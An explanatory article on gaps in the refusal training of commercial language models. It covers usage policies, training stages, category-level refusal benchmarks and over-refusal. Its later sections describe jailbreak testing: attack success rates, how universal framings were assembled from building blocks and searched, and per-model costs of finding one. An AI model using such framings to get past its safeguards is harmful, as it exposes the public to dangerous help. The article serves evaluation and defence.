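# Why refusal training leaves gaps in the safeguards of commercial language models

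## What are models trained to refuse, and how?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to these models and train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or for insults aimed at a religious group. This part of the training is called refusal training. After it, a model may decline nearly every request in one category but answer many in another. It may also decline a plainly worded request but answer it in full once the user rewords it. Researchers call a rewording or context meant to get around a refusal an adversarial framing, or a jailbreak.

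Refusal training is only one of a provider's safeguards, which are all the measures that stop harmful output. Providers also use separate systems, called external filters, to screen a model's inputs or outputs, and they suspend the accounts of people who break their rules.

### From a usage policy to a list of forbidden scenarios

Those rules appear in a usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with a developer's models. Developers make the policy legally binding by writing it into their terms of service or copyright licences, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), and they enforce it by limiting a user's queries or banning the account. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban developing weapons, promoting self-harm and compiling people's private data without authorisation. They also ban real-money gambling, academic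 dishonesty, political campaigning and automating high-stakes decisions without human review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans many of the same uses, as well as sexually explicit content.

To test a model, researchers list the categories of use that a usage policy prohibits, called forbidden scenarios. They write questions for each scenario and count how many the model answers. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 13 scenarios from OpenAI's policy at the time, including illegal activity, hate speech, malware generation, political lobbying and legal opinion.

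Lobbying and legal opinion don't fit well in that list. A usage policy governs what a person does with a text, whereas refusal training shapes a model's reply to a message, and the message often doesn't show how the text will be used. A student who asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War may hand it in as their own work, which OpenAI bans, or may want to read it. Similarly, a request to rank job applicants doesn't show whether a person will review the ranking.

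OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of instructions for the model, separate from the company's usage policy, that lists the cases in which the assistant should hold back. The usage policy bans political campaigning altogether, but under the *Model Spec* the assistant should write a persuasive speech in favour of an election candidate if the speech is for a general audience. It should decline to write a letter that plays on one neighbour's insecurities, or posts aimed at the economic anxieties of young adults in a particular country. A model that writes the general speech has done what OpenAI intends, even if the user then breaks the policy with it. If a test marks the speech as a failure, the reason is a difference between the two documents rather than a weakness in the training.

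Some of the gap is deliberate. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that the model should refuse a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting but help a shopkeeper who wants to know which methods to look out for. A thief can pose as a shopkeeper, but OpenAI classed that as misuse by the user, not misbehaviour by the model, and left it to account enforcement.

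Developers have to decide how a model should respond to unsafe requests as well as which requests are unsafe. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), which describes a training method from OpenAI, separates a content policy, which defines the unsafe requests, from a behaviour policy, which assigns a type of reply to each kind of request. The reply can be a hard refusal, which is a firm no, a soft refusal, in which the model declines or responds with care (for instance when a user mentions self-harm), or full compliance. The content policy also identifies harmless requests that are close to the line, so that the model will comply with them. Training without such cases tends to produce over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

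The preferred form of refusal has also changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company moved its specification to "safe completion", in which the model withholds the dangerous part and helps with what it safely can. Such a reply is harder to score as either refused or answered.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large and varied collection. The model learns grammar, facts and programming this way, along with whatever the text contains about fraud or explosives. Developers often filter out material relevant to requests that their policies forbid, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* notes, but broad knowledge of a subject usually has both harmful and harmless uses. The result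 is a base model, which continues a given text and has not been trained when to refuse.

Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect example requests with good replies, written by people or by other models, and train the model to make those replies more probable. They train it to refuse in the same way, using examples that pair a request from a forbidden scenario with a refusal. Developers commonly mix the two kinds of example in one stage, called supervised fine-tuning.

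The developer next trains the assistant using comparisons and scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons by following written principles. In both methods, the assistant learns what to refuse from these judgments. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its specification to guide the people who provide human feedback. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes a more direct method, in which a language model grades each reply against explicit rules and the developer combines that grade with the reward model's score.

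Commercial providers publish little about their exact training recipes, but some open projects publish everything. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents an open recipe that starts with supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, and the last is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

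The successor project, OLMo 3, released a copy of the model from each training stage, so researchers can see where the refusals come from. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to these copies and had another model judge the answers. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests in 45 categories, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the version built for ordinary instructions did so 3.0% of the time. Preference optimisation raised the rate again, and it was 3.9% in the final model, after reinforcement learning. On a second set of requests, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the final model.

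In this family, the supervised stage produced most of the reduction in unsafe answers, and the later stages reversed a little of it. The same may not be true of commercial models, which, according to their makers' descriptions, have far more safety data in their later stages. The base model's 39% also needs careful interpretation, since a base model may ramble instead of answering, and rambling counts as safe. The OLMo figures do show that reinforcement learning has no built-in tendency towards refusal. Latif and colleagues also tested versions from RL-Zero, a separate branch that used only reinforcement learning. The version trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, well above the base model's rate, while the one trained on instruction following gave them to 10.3%.

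None of these stages gives the model an explicit set of rules that anyone can extract from it. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their own policy in each of the 45 SORRY-Bench categories and sorted the replies by type, such as an absolute ban or a refusal with stated exceptions. All four models gave the same type of rule in only five categories.

### The objective in reinforcement learning

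The standard form of reinforcement learning from feedback looks for the weights θ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right) \right]
$$

Here x is a prompt from the training collection D, and y is a reply. The model in training, π_θ, assigns a probability to every possible reply to x. The reward r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x, and 𝔼 means an average. The first term is therefore the average score of the model's own replies to the training prompts.

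The second term is a penalty for change. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy:

$$
\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}
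$$

The penalty is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the new model gives higher probability to replies that were improbable under the copy. The number β sets its strength. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment. Without it, training will lead the model to produce strange replies that score well but that no person would want, and may damage skills the model already had.

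For a single prompt, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the only possible replies are an answer, which earns a reward of 0, and a refusal, which earns 1. If the reference model refuses 10% of the time, the best model refuses about 45% of the time when β is 0.5 and about 94% when β is 0.2. If the reference model already refuses 90% of the time, the best model refuses more than 98% of the time even when β is 0.5. The refusal rate therefore depends on the reward, on β and on how often the model already refuses after the supervised stage.

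Both averages are taken over D, so a kind of prompt that never appears in D has no direct influence on the result. The model's behaviour on such prompts depends on how training on other prompts carries over. The reward also combines helpfulness and safety into a single number. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) based the two standard explanations of refusal failures, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, on features of training like these. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

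### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

A commercial chatbot has several layers. An external filter may check a request before the model receives it, and another may check the reply before the user sees it. Strictly speaking, a refusal is text that the model itself generates. If the first filter blocks a request, the model has not refused it, because the model never received it. A filter's block and a model's refusal can look much the same on screen.

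Anthropic tells users that triggering one of its real-time blocks does not by itself mean they have violated its usage policy. It also lets customers in some fields, such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, apply for adjusted safeguards, so two customers can send the same request to the same model and get different results.

Tests of commercial products often measure refusal training and filters together. Mittal reached all four models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and scored the replies by their text. A program looked for stock phrases of refusal and counted any reply shorter than 30 characters as a refusal, and another model judged the mixed cases. This kind of scoring cannot by itself distinguish a brief refusal written by the model from a brief notice inserted by a filter. Testing both layers together is a sensible way to find out what users will encounter, but it cannot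 show how much of the protection comes from refusal training. It also makes comparisons over time uncertain, since a provider can change a filter without retraining the model. Researchers can measure refusal training more cleanly in models with published weights, which they can run without a filter, but the results may not carry over to the commercial models that most people use.

### Baseline compliance rate and attack success rate

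Suppose a user asks a model how to get into a cinema without paying, and the model declines. The user then puts the same question inside a fictional setting, and the model describes a method that would work in a real cinema. The fictional setting is the adversarial framing, which changes only how the request is presented.

Suppose a researcher has 100 forbidden requests of this sort. The model answers 8 of them when asked in plain words, so its baseline compliance rate is 8%. It answers 45 of them under the fictional framing, so the attack success rate of that framing is 45%. Reporting only the 45% would make the framing look more effective than it is, because the model would have answered some of those requests anyway. If all 8 are among the 45, the framing accounts for 37 new answers.

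Some studies avoid the problem by choosing their requests differently. For their larger test set, Wei and colleagues kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, had refused in plain form. This guaranteed that both models had a baseline compliance rate of zero. In the cinema example, the same procedure would discard the 8 requests and give 37 successes out of 92, or about 40%, even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

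The figure also depends on what counts as an answer. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response to the original request, without checking whether it was accurate, and labelled replies that missed the point "unclear". Latif and colleagues asked whether the text gave substantive help, and they scored a model's visible reasoning separately from its final answer, since a model can set out the harmful material while reasoning and then refuse. Researchers must also decide whether the reworded request is still forbidden. If a cinema manager wants to stop people getting in without paying and asks how they do it, OpenAI's shoplifting example calls for a helpful answer. A researcher who scores that answer as a successful attack counts correct behaviour as a failure.

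## Which forbidden requests do models refuse, and which do they answer?

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about 1% of plainly worded questions about illegal activity and 97% of those about political lobbying, although OpenAI's usage policy restricted both. Much of this pattern persists in later models, which refuse nearly every request for help with violence but answer about half of the requests for advice in specialised fields such as law and medicine.

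### Thirteen scenarios in 2023

The GPT-4 figures come from Shen and colleagues, who tested six models in 13 forbidden scenarios. For each scenario, they gave GPT-4 the wording of OpenAI's policy, asked it for 30 questions that it could not answer under that policy, and checked the questions by hand. Among 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites, they found 1,405 jailbreaks. They grouped the ones with similar text and picked five from each of the 11 main groups. They then asked each model every question five times with each of these 55 jailbreaks, which gave 107,250 samples per model. As a control, they also asked every question without a jailbreak.

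A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, rather than describing the subject in general terms. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400. Errors at that rate could explain differences of a few percentage points between scenarios, but not a difference between 1% and 97%.

The table gives the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in four of the scenarios.

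| Forbidden scenario | Baseline compliance rate | Average attack success rate, all framings | Attack success rate, most effective framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100.0% |
| Hate speech | 24.0% | 51.2% | 100.0% |
| Privacy violation | 22.0% | 58.5% | 100.0% |
| Political lobbying | 97.3% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 answered at most 12% of the plain questions about fraud, malware and physical harm, but 79% of those about pornography and 80% of those seeking legal or financial advice. Under the most effective framing, it answered at least 99% of the questions in every category. The categories therefore differ mainly in how the model treats a plain request.

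Political lobbying is the only row in which the average framing lowered the rate. The average covers all 55 framings, many of which suited the question badly. Since GPT-4 already answered nearly every plain question about lobbying, a framing could hardly raise the rate and could easily lower it. Shen and colleagues found examples of this when they read the replies. GPT-3.5 responded in detail to a plain request for campaign emails aimed at different demographic groups. Under a sexual role-play framing, it declined the same request because writing emails was not part of the role, rather than for safety reasons. The lobbying rate fell in five of the six models, and in Google's PaLM 2 the average framing also lowered the rates for pornography, economic harm, and legal and financial advice.

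Results from two of the smaller models suggest that the unevenness comes from the examples a model learns from, rather than from what it knows about each subject. Databricks trained Dolly on 15,000 examples written by its employees, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dolly answered at least two-thirds of the plain questions in every scenario, including 77% of those about illegal activity. Vicuna's developers also skipped reinforcement learning, but they trained their model on 70,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Vicuna answered 7% of the plain questions about illegal activity and 80% of those about lobbying, much like GPT-3.5, which answered 5% and 97%. Vicuna probably picked up this pattern from ChatGPT's replies.

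The pattern of plain refusals also changed little over the year. Shen and colleagues tested the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, which on average answered 41% to 42% of forbidden questions asked plainly. When the questions were placed inside attack framings, the average success rate fell from 68.5% in March to 10.3% in November. The November version refused even simple arithmetic under many of the framings, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the framings themselves. Such a safeguard would not change, on average, how often a model answers forbidden questions asked plainly.

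### Fourteen harm categories in 2026

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports how 16 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to 200 harmful requests. The researchers took 132 of the requests from SORRY-Bench and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, sorted the requests into 14 categories, and the researchers kept only those it labelled unsafe. They did not add adversarial framings.

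The models replied without complying in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17% and complied partly in 4%. A provider's filter blocked the request in about 2%. Non-compliance ranged from 47% for specialised advice to about 95% for violent crimes. It was 92% for sex-related crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm. Averaging the 16 models' non-compliance rates gives about 86% for privacy, 78% for hate, 73% for elections and 70% for defamation.

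The models differed most in the middle of this range. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 92% of the requests about violent crimes but only 17% of those for defamatory text, while Claude Opus 4.6 declined 92% of the defamation requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 20% of the requests for specialised advice and 50% of those about elections, while GPT-5.3 declined 50% and 100% respectively. These percentages are based on few requests. Half of the categories contain only ten, so a single reply can change a model's rate there by ten points.

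Surprisingly, the average for child sexual exploitation was only about 77%, below the average for privacy. Of the 25 requests in that category, 17 came from real conversations, and an automatic classifier had labeled them, so some may have been milder than the label suggests. The rates also leave out every request that a filter blocked, which may include some of the worst ones.

Only a few comparisons between the 2023 and 2026 studies are sound. Both studies gave models plain requests, so the figures from Li and colleagues can be compared with the 2023 baseline compliance rates, but not with the attack success rates. The categories fall in roughly the same order in both studies, with crime and violence among those models refused most often and professional advice among those they answered most often. This similarity is informative because the studies used different questions, models and judges.

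The two studies' refusal rates can't be compared directly. GPT-4 declined 20% of the legal questions in 2023 and the newer models declined 47% of the requests for specialised advice, but the studies differed too much to show that refusals of advice more than doubled. GPT-4 wrote the 2023 questions from the text of a policy, while Li and colleagues used requests that a classifier had already labelled unsafe, a rule that excluded 87 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. Li and colleagues also counted partial answers separately, whereas the 2023 judge had to classify each reply as an answer or not. The category names don't match either, so a request about "elections" need not be a request for lobbying material.

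### Finer categories: SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench

Broad categories can hide large differences in which requests models refuse. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) divided unsafe requests into 44 narrow categories and wrote or collected ten requests for each (Latif and colleagues and Mittal used a version with 45 categories). They tested 56 models and counted a reply as an answer if it gave substantial help, even if it opened with a warning or an apology.

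On average, the models answered only 9% to 11% of the requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. Most models answered most of the ten requests for legal advice. The exception was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which refused them all. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused every request, so reliable refusal is possible in nearly all of them, at least when requests are worded plainly.

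The share of requests answered rose from one Meta model to a later one but fell between two Google models. Meta's largest Llama 2 model answered 12% of all the requests, and the Llama 3 model of the same size answered 35%. Google's Gemini Pro answered 33%, and Gemini 1.5 answered 7%. Xie and colleagues suggest that such shifts reflect the developers' changing priorities.

In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead drew 314 specific risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and sorted them into 45 categories. Of their 5,694 prompts, 1,873 are basic, and the rest reword these in an uncommon dialect or with an appeal to authority. The results therefore combine models' compliance with the basic prompts and the effect of mild rewording.

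Across 22 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 89% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to 15% for Databricks' DBRX Instruct. The models refused hate speech most consistently. They seldom refused to give advice in regulated fields such as law, medicine and finance, and they fairly often complied with requests to make automated decisions about people or write political persuasion.

Naphade and colleagues (2026) updated the test in July 2026 and published the newest category scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*. They tested 14 models in four languages with two prompts for each of 335 risks, one plain and one that opened with an appeal to authority. A judge gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive reply and 0 for full compliance. A category score of 0.5 can therefore mean that a model refused half of the prompts and fully complied with the rest, or that it was evasive every time.

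GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt, so their scores don't measure refusal training. The other 12 models, most of them older or smaller than their makers' current best, ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows four of these 12.

| Category | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
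|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Privacy violations | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fraud | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Political persuasion | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Advice in regulated fields | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Automated decision-making | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every prompt about fraud and disinformation, while GPT-4o complied with most of them. The models hardly differed on automated decision-making, where none of the 12 scored above 0.21. A category where some models refuse everything and others refuse almost nothing probably needs a different explanation from one where nearly all models comply.

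### Adult content and military uses

Refusals could be uneven for three reasons. The developer may never have wanted the model to refuse a certain category of request. The harm may depend on facts outside the conversation, which the model cannot see. Or refusal training may have included too few examples of that category.

Each of these causes should produce a different pattern of answers and refusals. If the developer's policy is responsible, the model's behaviour should change when the policy does. If the harm is not apparent, nearly every model should answer, except any that refuse the whole subject. If the model has had too little training, it should refuse one request but answer a very similar one that the policy treats the same way.

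Adult content provides the clearest evidence that developers' policies affect which requests models refuse. Earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused most of SORRY-Bench's requests for advice on adult topics. GPT-4o answered most of them but refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing. OpenAI released this version of GPT-4o in May 2024, the same month it published its first *Model Spec*, which, as Xie and colleagues point out, allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. Claude and Gemini models, whose developers had their own policies, refused nearly all of the requests for advice.

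GPT-4's 2023 rate of 79% for pornography may consist partly of answers that OpenAI did not mind. OpenAI's policy at the time exempted sex education and wellness, and the example question that Shen and colleagues give asks what adult content exists online, not for the model to write any.

The evidence on military uses is weaker. OpenAI removed military activity and warfare from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that two newer versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer than 10% of the prompts in that category. They attribute the low rate to the new policy. But one of those versions dates from November 2023, two months before the policy changed. OpenAI may have changed the training first and the policy afterwards. The average refusal rate across all the categories in OpenAI's policy also fell, from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest, so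 the drop in military refusals may be part of a general decline.

### Professional advice and automated decisions

OpenAI's 2023 policy banned only tailored legal advice given "without a qualified person reviewing the information". One question in the study by Shen and colleagues is how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax. A model given this question has no information about whether a solicitor will check its answer.

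A typical AIR-Bench prompt on automated decisions gives a fictional bank customer's credit score, income and debts and asks whether to approve a loan. To pass, a model must at least warn against using its answer for a real decision, but most models decide without this warning. As with a request to rank job applicants, the prompt doesn't show whether a person will review the result.

Low scores from nearly every model are to be expected if the harm depends on facts the model can't see. But a developer can still train a model to refuse the whole subject. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every SORRY-Bench request in all five advice categories, so other developers could have achieved the same result. They may have decided that this would be over-refusal, because it would turn away too many people with ordinary questions.

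Policy and context are hard to separate for these two categories, because the missing context is a good reason for a developer not to ask for refusals. The Claude 3 models, for example, refused more than 90% of the prompts for most of the risks in Anthropic's own usage policy, but fewer than 20% of those seeking advice in regulated fields, which the policy also covered. Zeng and colleagues conclude that either the models need stronger safeguards or the policy needs clearer wording. Anthropic may instead have meant the rule for its customers and not wanted the models to enforce it by refusing.

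Sparse refusal training could also contribute, but the scores give no particular reason to think so. When nearly every model complies with nearly every request in a category, there is no uneven pattern of refusals to explain.

### Political campaigning

Missing context can only partly explain why GPT-4 answered forbidden requests about political lobbying. OpenAI's 2023 policy prohibited generating campaign material in high volumes, and a single request does not show how many others the user has sent. But the policy also prohibited material personalised for particular demographic groups, and some of the questions in the 2023 study explicitly asked for it. The wording of those requests was enough to identify them as forbidden, yet GPT-4 answered 97% of the questions in the lobbying scenario.

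The two remaining explanations are that OpenAI left the rule out of its instructions for refusal training, or that it included the rule but with too few examples to have an effect. OpenAI had not yet published a *Model Spec* in 2023, so no public document shows which is correct.

Later results suggest that developers have considerable control over what their models refuse. GPT-4o declined half of the election requests in the study by Li and colleagues, and GPT-5 declined all of them. In the AIR-Bench update, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 on political persuasion and GPT-4o scored 0.14. Each study gave its models the same requests, so the differences must come from what the developers wanted or how thoroughly they trained for it. The data are not enough to tell which.

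### Privacy

Privacy is the standard example of a harm that depends on context. Giving someone's home address to a courier is harmless, but giving it to a stalker is dangerous. *Say Something Else* (2026) builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure violates privacy depends on who sends the information, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. People also disagree about which disclosures are violations. The paper concludes that an AI system cannot protect privacy with fixed filtering rules alone.

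Models refuse most privacy requests, so unseen context is probably not the main influence on the test results. GPT-4 declined 78% of the plain privacy questions in 2023, and the average refusal rate in the 2026 study was about 86%, the fourth highest of the 14 categories. In the AIR-Bench update, 11 of the 12 models that a filter did not block scored at least 0.50.

The likely reason is that the test questions make the harmful intent obvious. One question from 2023 asks how to collect personal information "unlawfully", and the prompts in AIR-Bench were deliberately written to make the risky intention clear. A model can recognise such requests without knowing anything about the user. Real requests for someone's address or medical history seldom include their purpose, and a model might do much worse on them, either by helping a stalker or by refusing a courier. These tests don't measure how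 often either error happens.

Testing the context explanation properly would require pairs of requests that use the same words but come with different information about the people involved. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this with an experiment in which models had to refuse to disclose a third party's confidential information while completing other, harmless communication tasks. The models refused less often when they acted through software tools, and for some models the drop was larger than for ordinary harmful requests. So even when the relevant facts are available, a model may fail to act on them. The context explanation remains plausible for privacy requests in everyday use, but the category scores do not support it.

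### Self-harm, hate speech and fraud

Having too few refusal examples in training is the hardest cause to test, because commercial developers do not publish how many they use for each category. Researchers could test it directly by training several copies of one model with different numbers of examples and comparing the results, but none of these benchmark studies did that.

Earlier test sets covered the categories unevenly. Xie and colleagues sorted the requests from ten such sets and found about three times as many on fraud as on self-harm, and few on privacy violations involving personal data. The models in the 2026 study nevertheless declined 91% of the requests about suicide and self-harm, compared with about 80% of those about non-violent crimes. If developers had trained them on similar collections, refusals would have been weak in neglected categories such as self-harm.

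Zeng and colleagues examined three leading test sets and found no prompts on automated decisions, non-consensual nudity or attempts to sow social division. Models' refusal scores are very low for automated decisions, but nearly all models score above 0.75 on the other two categories. A topic's absence from the test sets therefore doesn't reliably predict whether models will refuse requests about it. Developers' private training data may already have covered more topics than the test sets, or developers may have filled the gaps after these surveys appeared in 2024.

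Differences within a category are better evidence of thin training. In AIR-Bench 2024, models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. OpenAI's 2023 policy named all three in one clause on self-harm, so it gave no reason to treat them differently. The harm also depends less on who is asking than it does with a loan decision. Thin training fits this result better than the other two causes do, although the prompts about cutting may have been milder.

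Similarly, all the models refused most of the hate speech prompts about age, but many had low refusal rates for those about genetic information, gender or occupation. Developers' policies could explain part of this, since OpenAI's rule concerned hatred based on identity, and a developer may not count an insult to a profession as hate speech. That explanation is less convincing for gender.

GPT-4o's score of 0.25 on fraud is harder to explain. Companies ban fraud, and a request to deceive someone usually shows its purpose, so neither a permissive policy nor missing context explains the score well. Shen and colleagues had found that the older GPT-4 answered only 9% of their plain questions about fraud, but the two tests used very different prompts. Half of Naphade and colleagues' prompts open with an appeal to authority, and they do not report results for the plain prompts by category. GPT-4o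 may have had too little training on fraud, or it may refuse fraud requests in familiar wordings and fail to recognise them in others.

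## How well do current commercial models hold up under adversarial framings?

In July 2026, none of 1,500 fixed adversarial framings worked reliably against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 249 worked reliably against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. That spring, however, US government investigators had gotten Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to provide information useful for planning an attack, in less than 12 hours each. Both findings can be correct because the tests used different requests and model versions and counted failure differently.

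### The resilience gap

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, designed its jailbreak test to measure each system on plain requests and under attack. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent each system 1,200 plainly worded prompts in 12 hazard categories, and a language model judged whether each response was hazardous. Software then rewrote every prompt with each tactic from a known set, such as role-play or translation, and the same judge scored the new responses.

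The safe rate is the share of responses that the judge considers non-hazardous. The resilience gap is the drop in that rate under attack:

$$
\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate}_{\text{plain}} - \text{safe rate}_{\text{attack}}
$$

If a system responds safely to 90% of plain prompts and 70% of the rewritten ones, its resilience gap is 20 percentage points.

Goel and colleagues published results for 39 text systems in October 2025. The average safe rate fell from 79.9% on plain prompts to 60.1% under attack, and no system did better under attack. MLCommons also gives each system one of five grades by comparing its share of hazardous responses with that of a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a "Good" system responds hazardously between 7.7% and 23.1% of the time, and a "Fair" one up to 46.3%. Under attack, 35 of the 39 systems received a lower grade: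 29 dropped by one grade and six by two.

The table gives the average safe rates for each hazard, in order of the size of the gap.

| Hazard | Plain prompts | Under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Defamation | 81.8% | 58.5% | 23.3 |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.3% | 60.0% | 22.3 |
| Intellectual property | 88.1% | 65.9% | 22.3 |
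| Privacy | 85.2% | 63.8% | 21.3 |
| Specialised advice | 84.9% | 64.6% | 20.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.9% | 61.9% | 20.0 |
| Violent crimes | 75.2% | 55.9% | 19.3 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.3% | 59.2% | 18.2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |

The safe rates for the safest and least safe hazards differ by 30 points on plain prompts but by only 13 under attack. The most effective framing in the 2023 study by Shen and colleagues also removed much of the difference between categories for GPT-4. Hate speech had the highest safe rate on plain prompts and fell the furthest under attack. Sexual content fell only slightly, mainly because the systems already did badly on it on plain prompts.

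These figures describe commercial chatbots only indirectly. MLCommons limits its draft benchmarks to models with published weights, so the 39 systems did not include ChatGPT, Claude or any other closed product. It also withholds the names of the models it tests.

The judge also made many mistakes. On a sample of 921 labelled items rewritten with the attack tactics, it passed 17% of the hazardous responses and flagged 30% of the safe ones. If it had also flagged 30% of safe responses to plain prompts, even a system that always responded safely would have had a measured hazard rate of 30%, but the average on those prompts was 20%. The judge therefore probably flagged a smaller share of safe responses to plain prompts, and this difference may account for part of the gap.

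The size of the gap also depends on which tactics are tested. Goel and colleagues gave every tactic equal weight, although the two strongest had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which starts from the same family of prompts but uses a different selection of tactics, reports a much wider gap, with the attack success rate across 31 leading models rising from 3.8% on the original wording to 55.8% after changes of style.

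### Universal jailbreaks in four leading models

A framing is most useful to an attacker if it works for almost any request, because the attacker can reuse it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for such framings for the research group FAR.AI. They tested 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a framing a universal jailbreak if it produced harmful answers to at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain.

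Half of the requests were technical questions with no stated purpose, which outside experts reviewed to check that the answers would have little legitimate use. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. A universal jailbreak had to work on both kinds, since neither made up 75% of the requests in a domain.

Timm and colleagues assembled the framings from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They first tried each framing on eight requests per domain, then on 24 if it worked on at least half, and on all 72 if it did so again. They wrote every framing in advance, including any follow-up message, and did not adapt it to the model's replies.

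| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random framings | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen framings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

The tester had not tailored the 500 framings to any model, but more than three-quarters of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The researchers estimate that someone with their tools could find a universal jailbreak by random search for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, they estimate that finding one would cost more than $14,000 in each domain, if one exists.

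Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Newer versions are not always safer. Ten of the expert-chosen framings were universal for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none were in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains.

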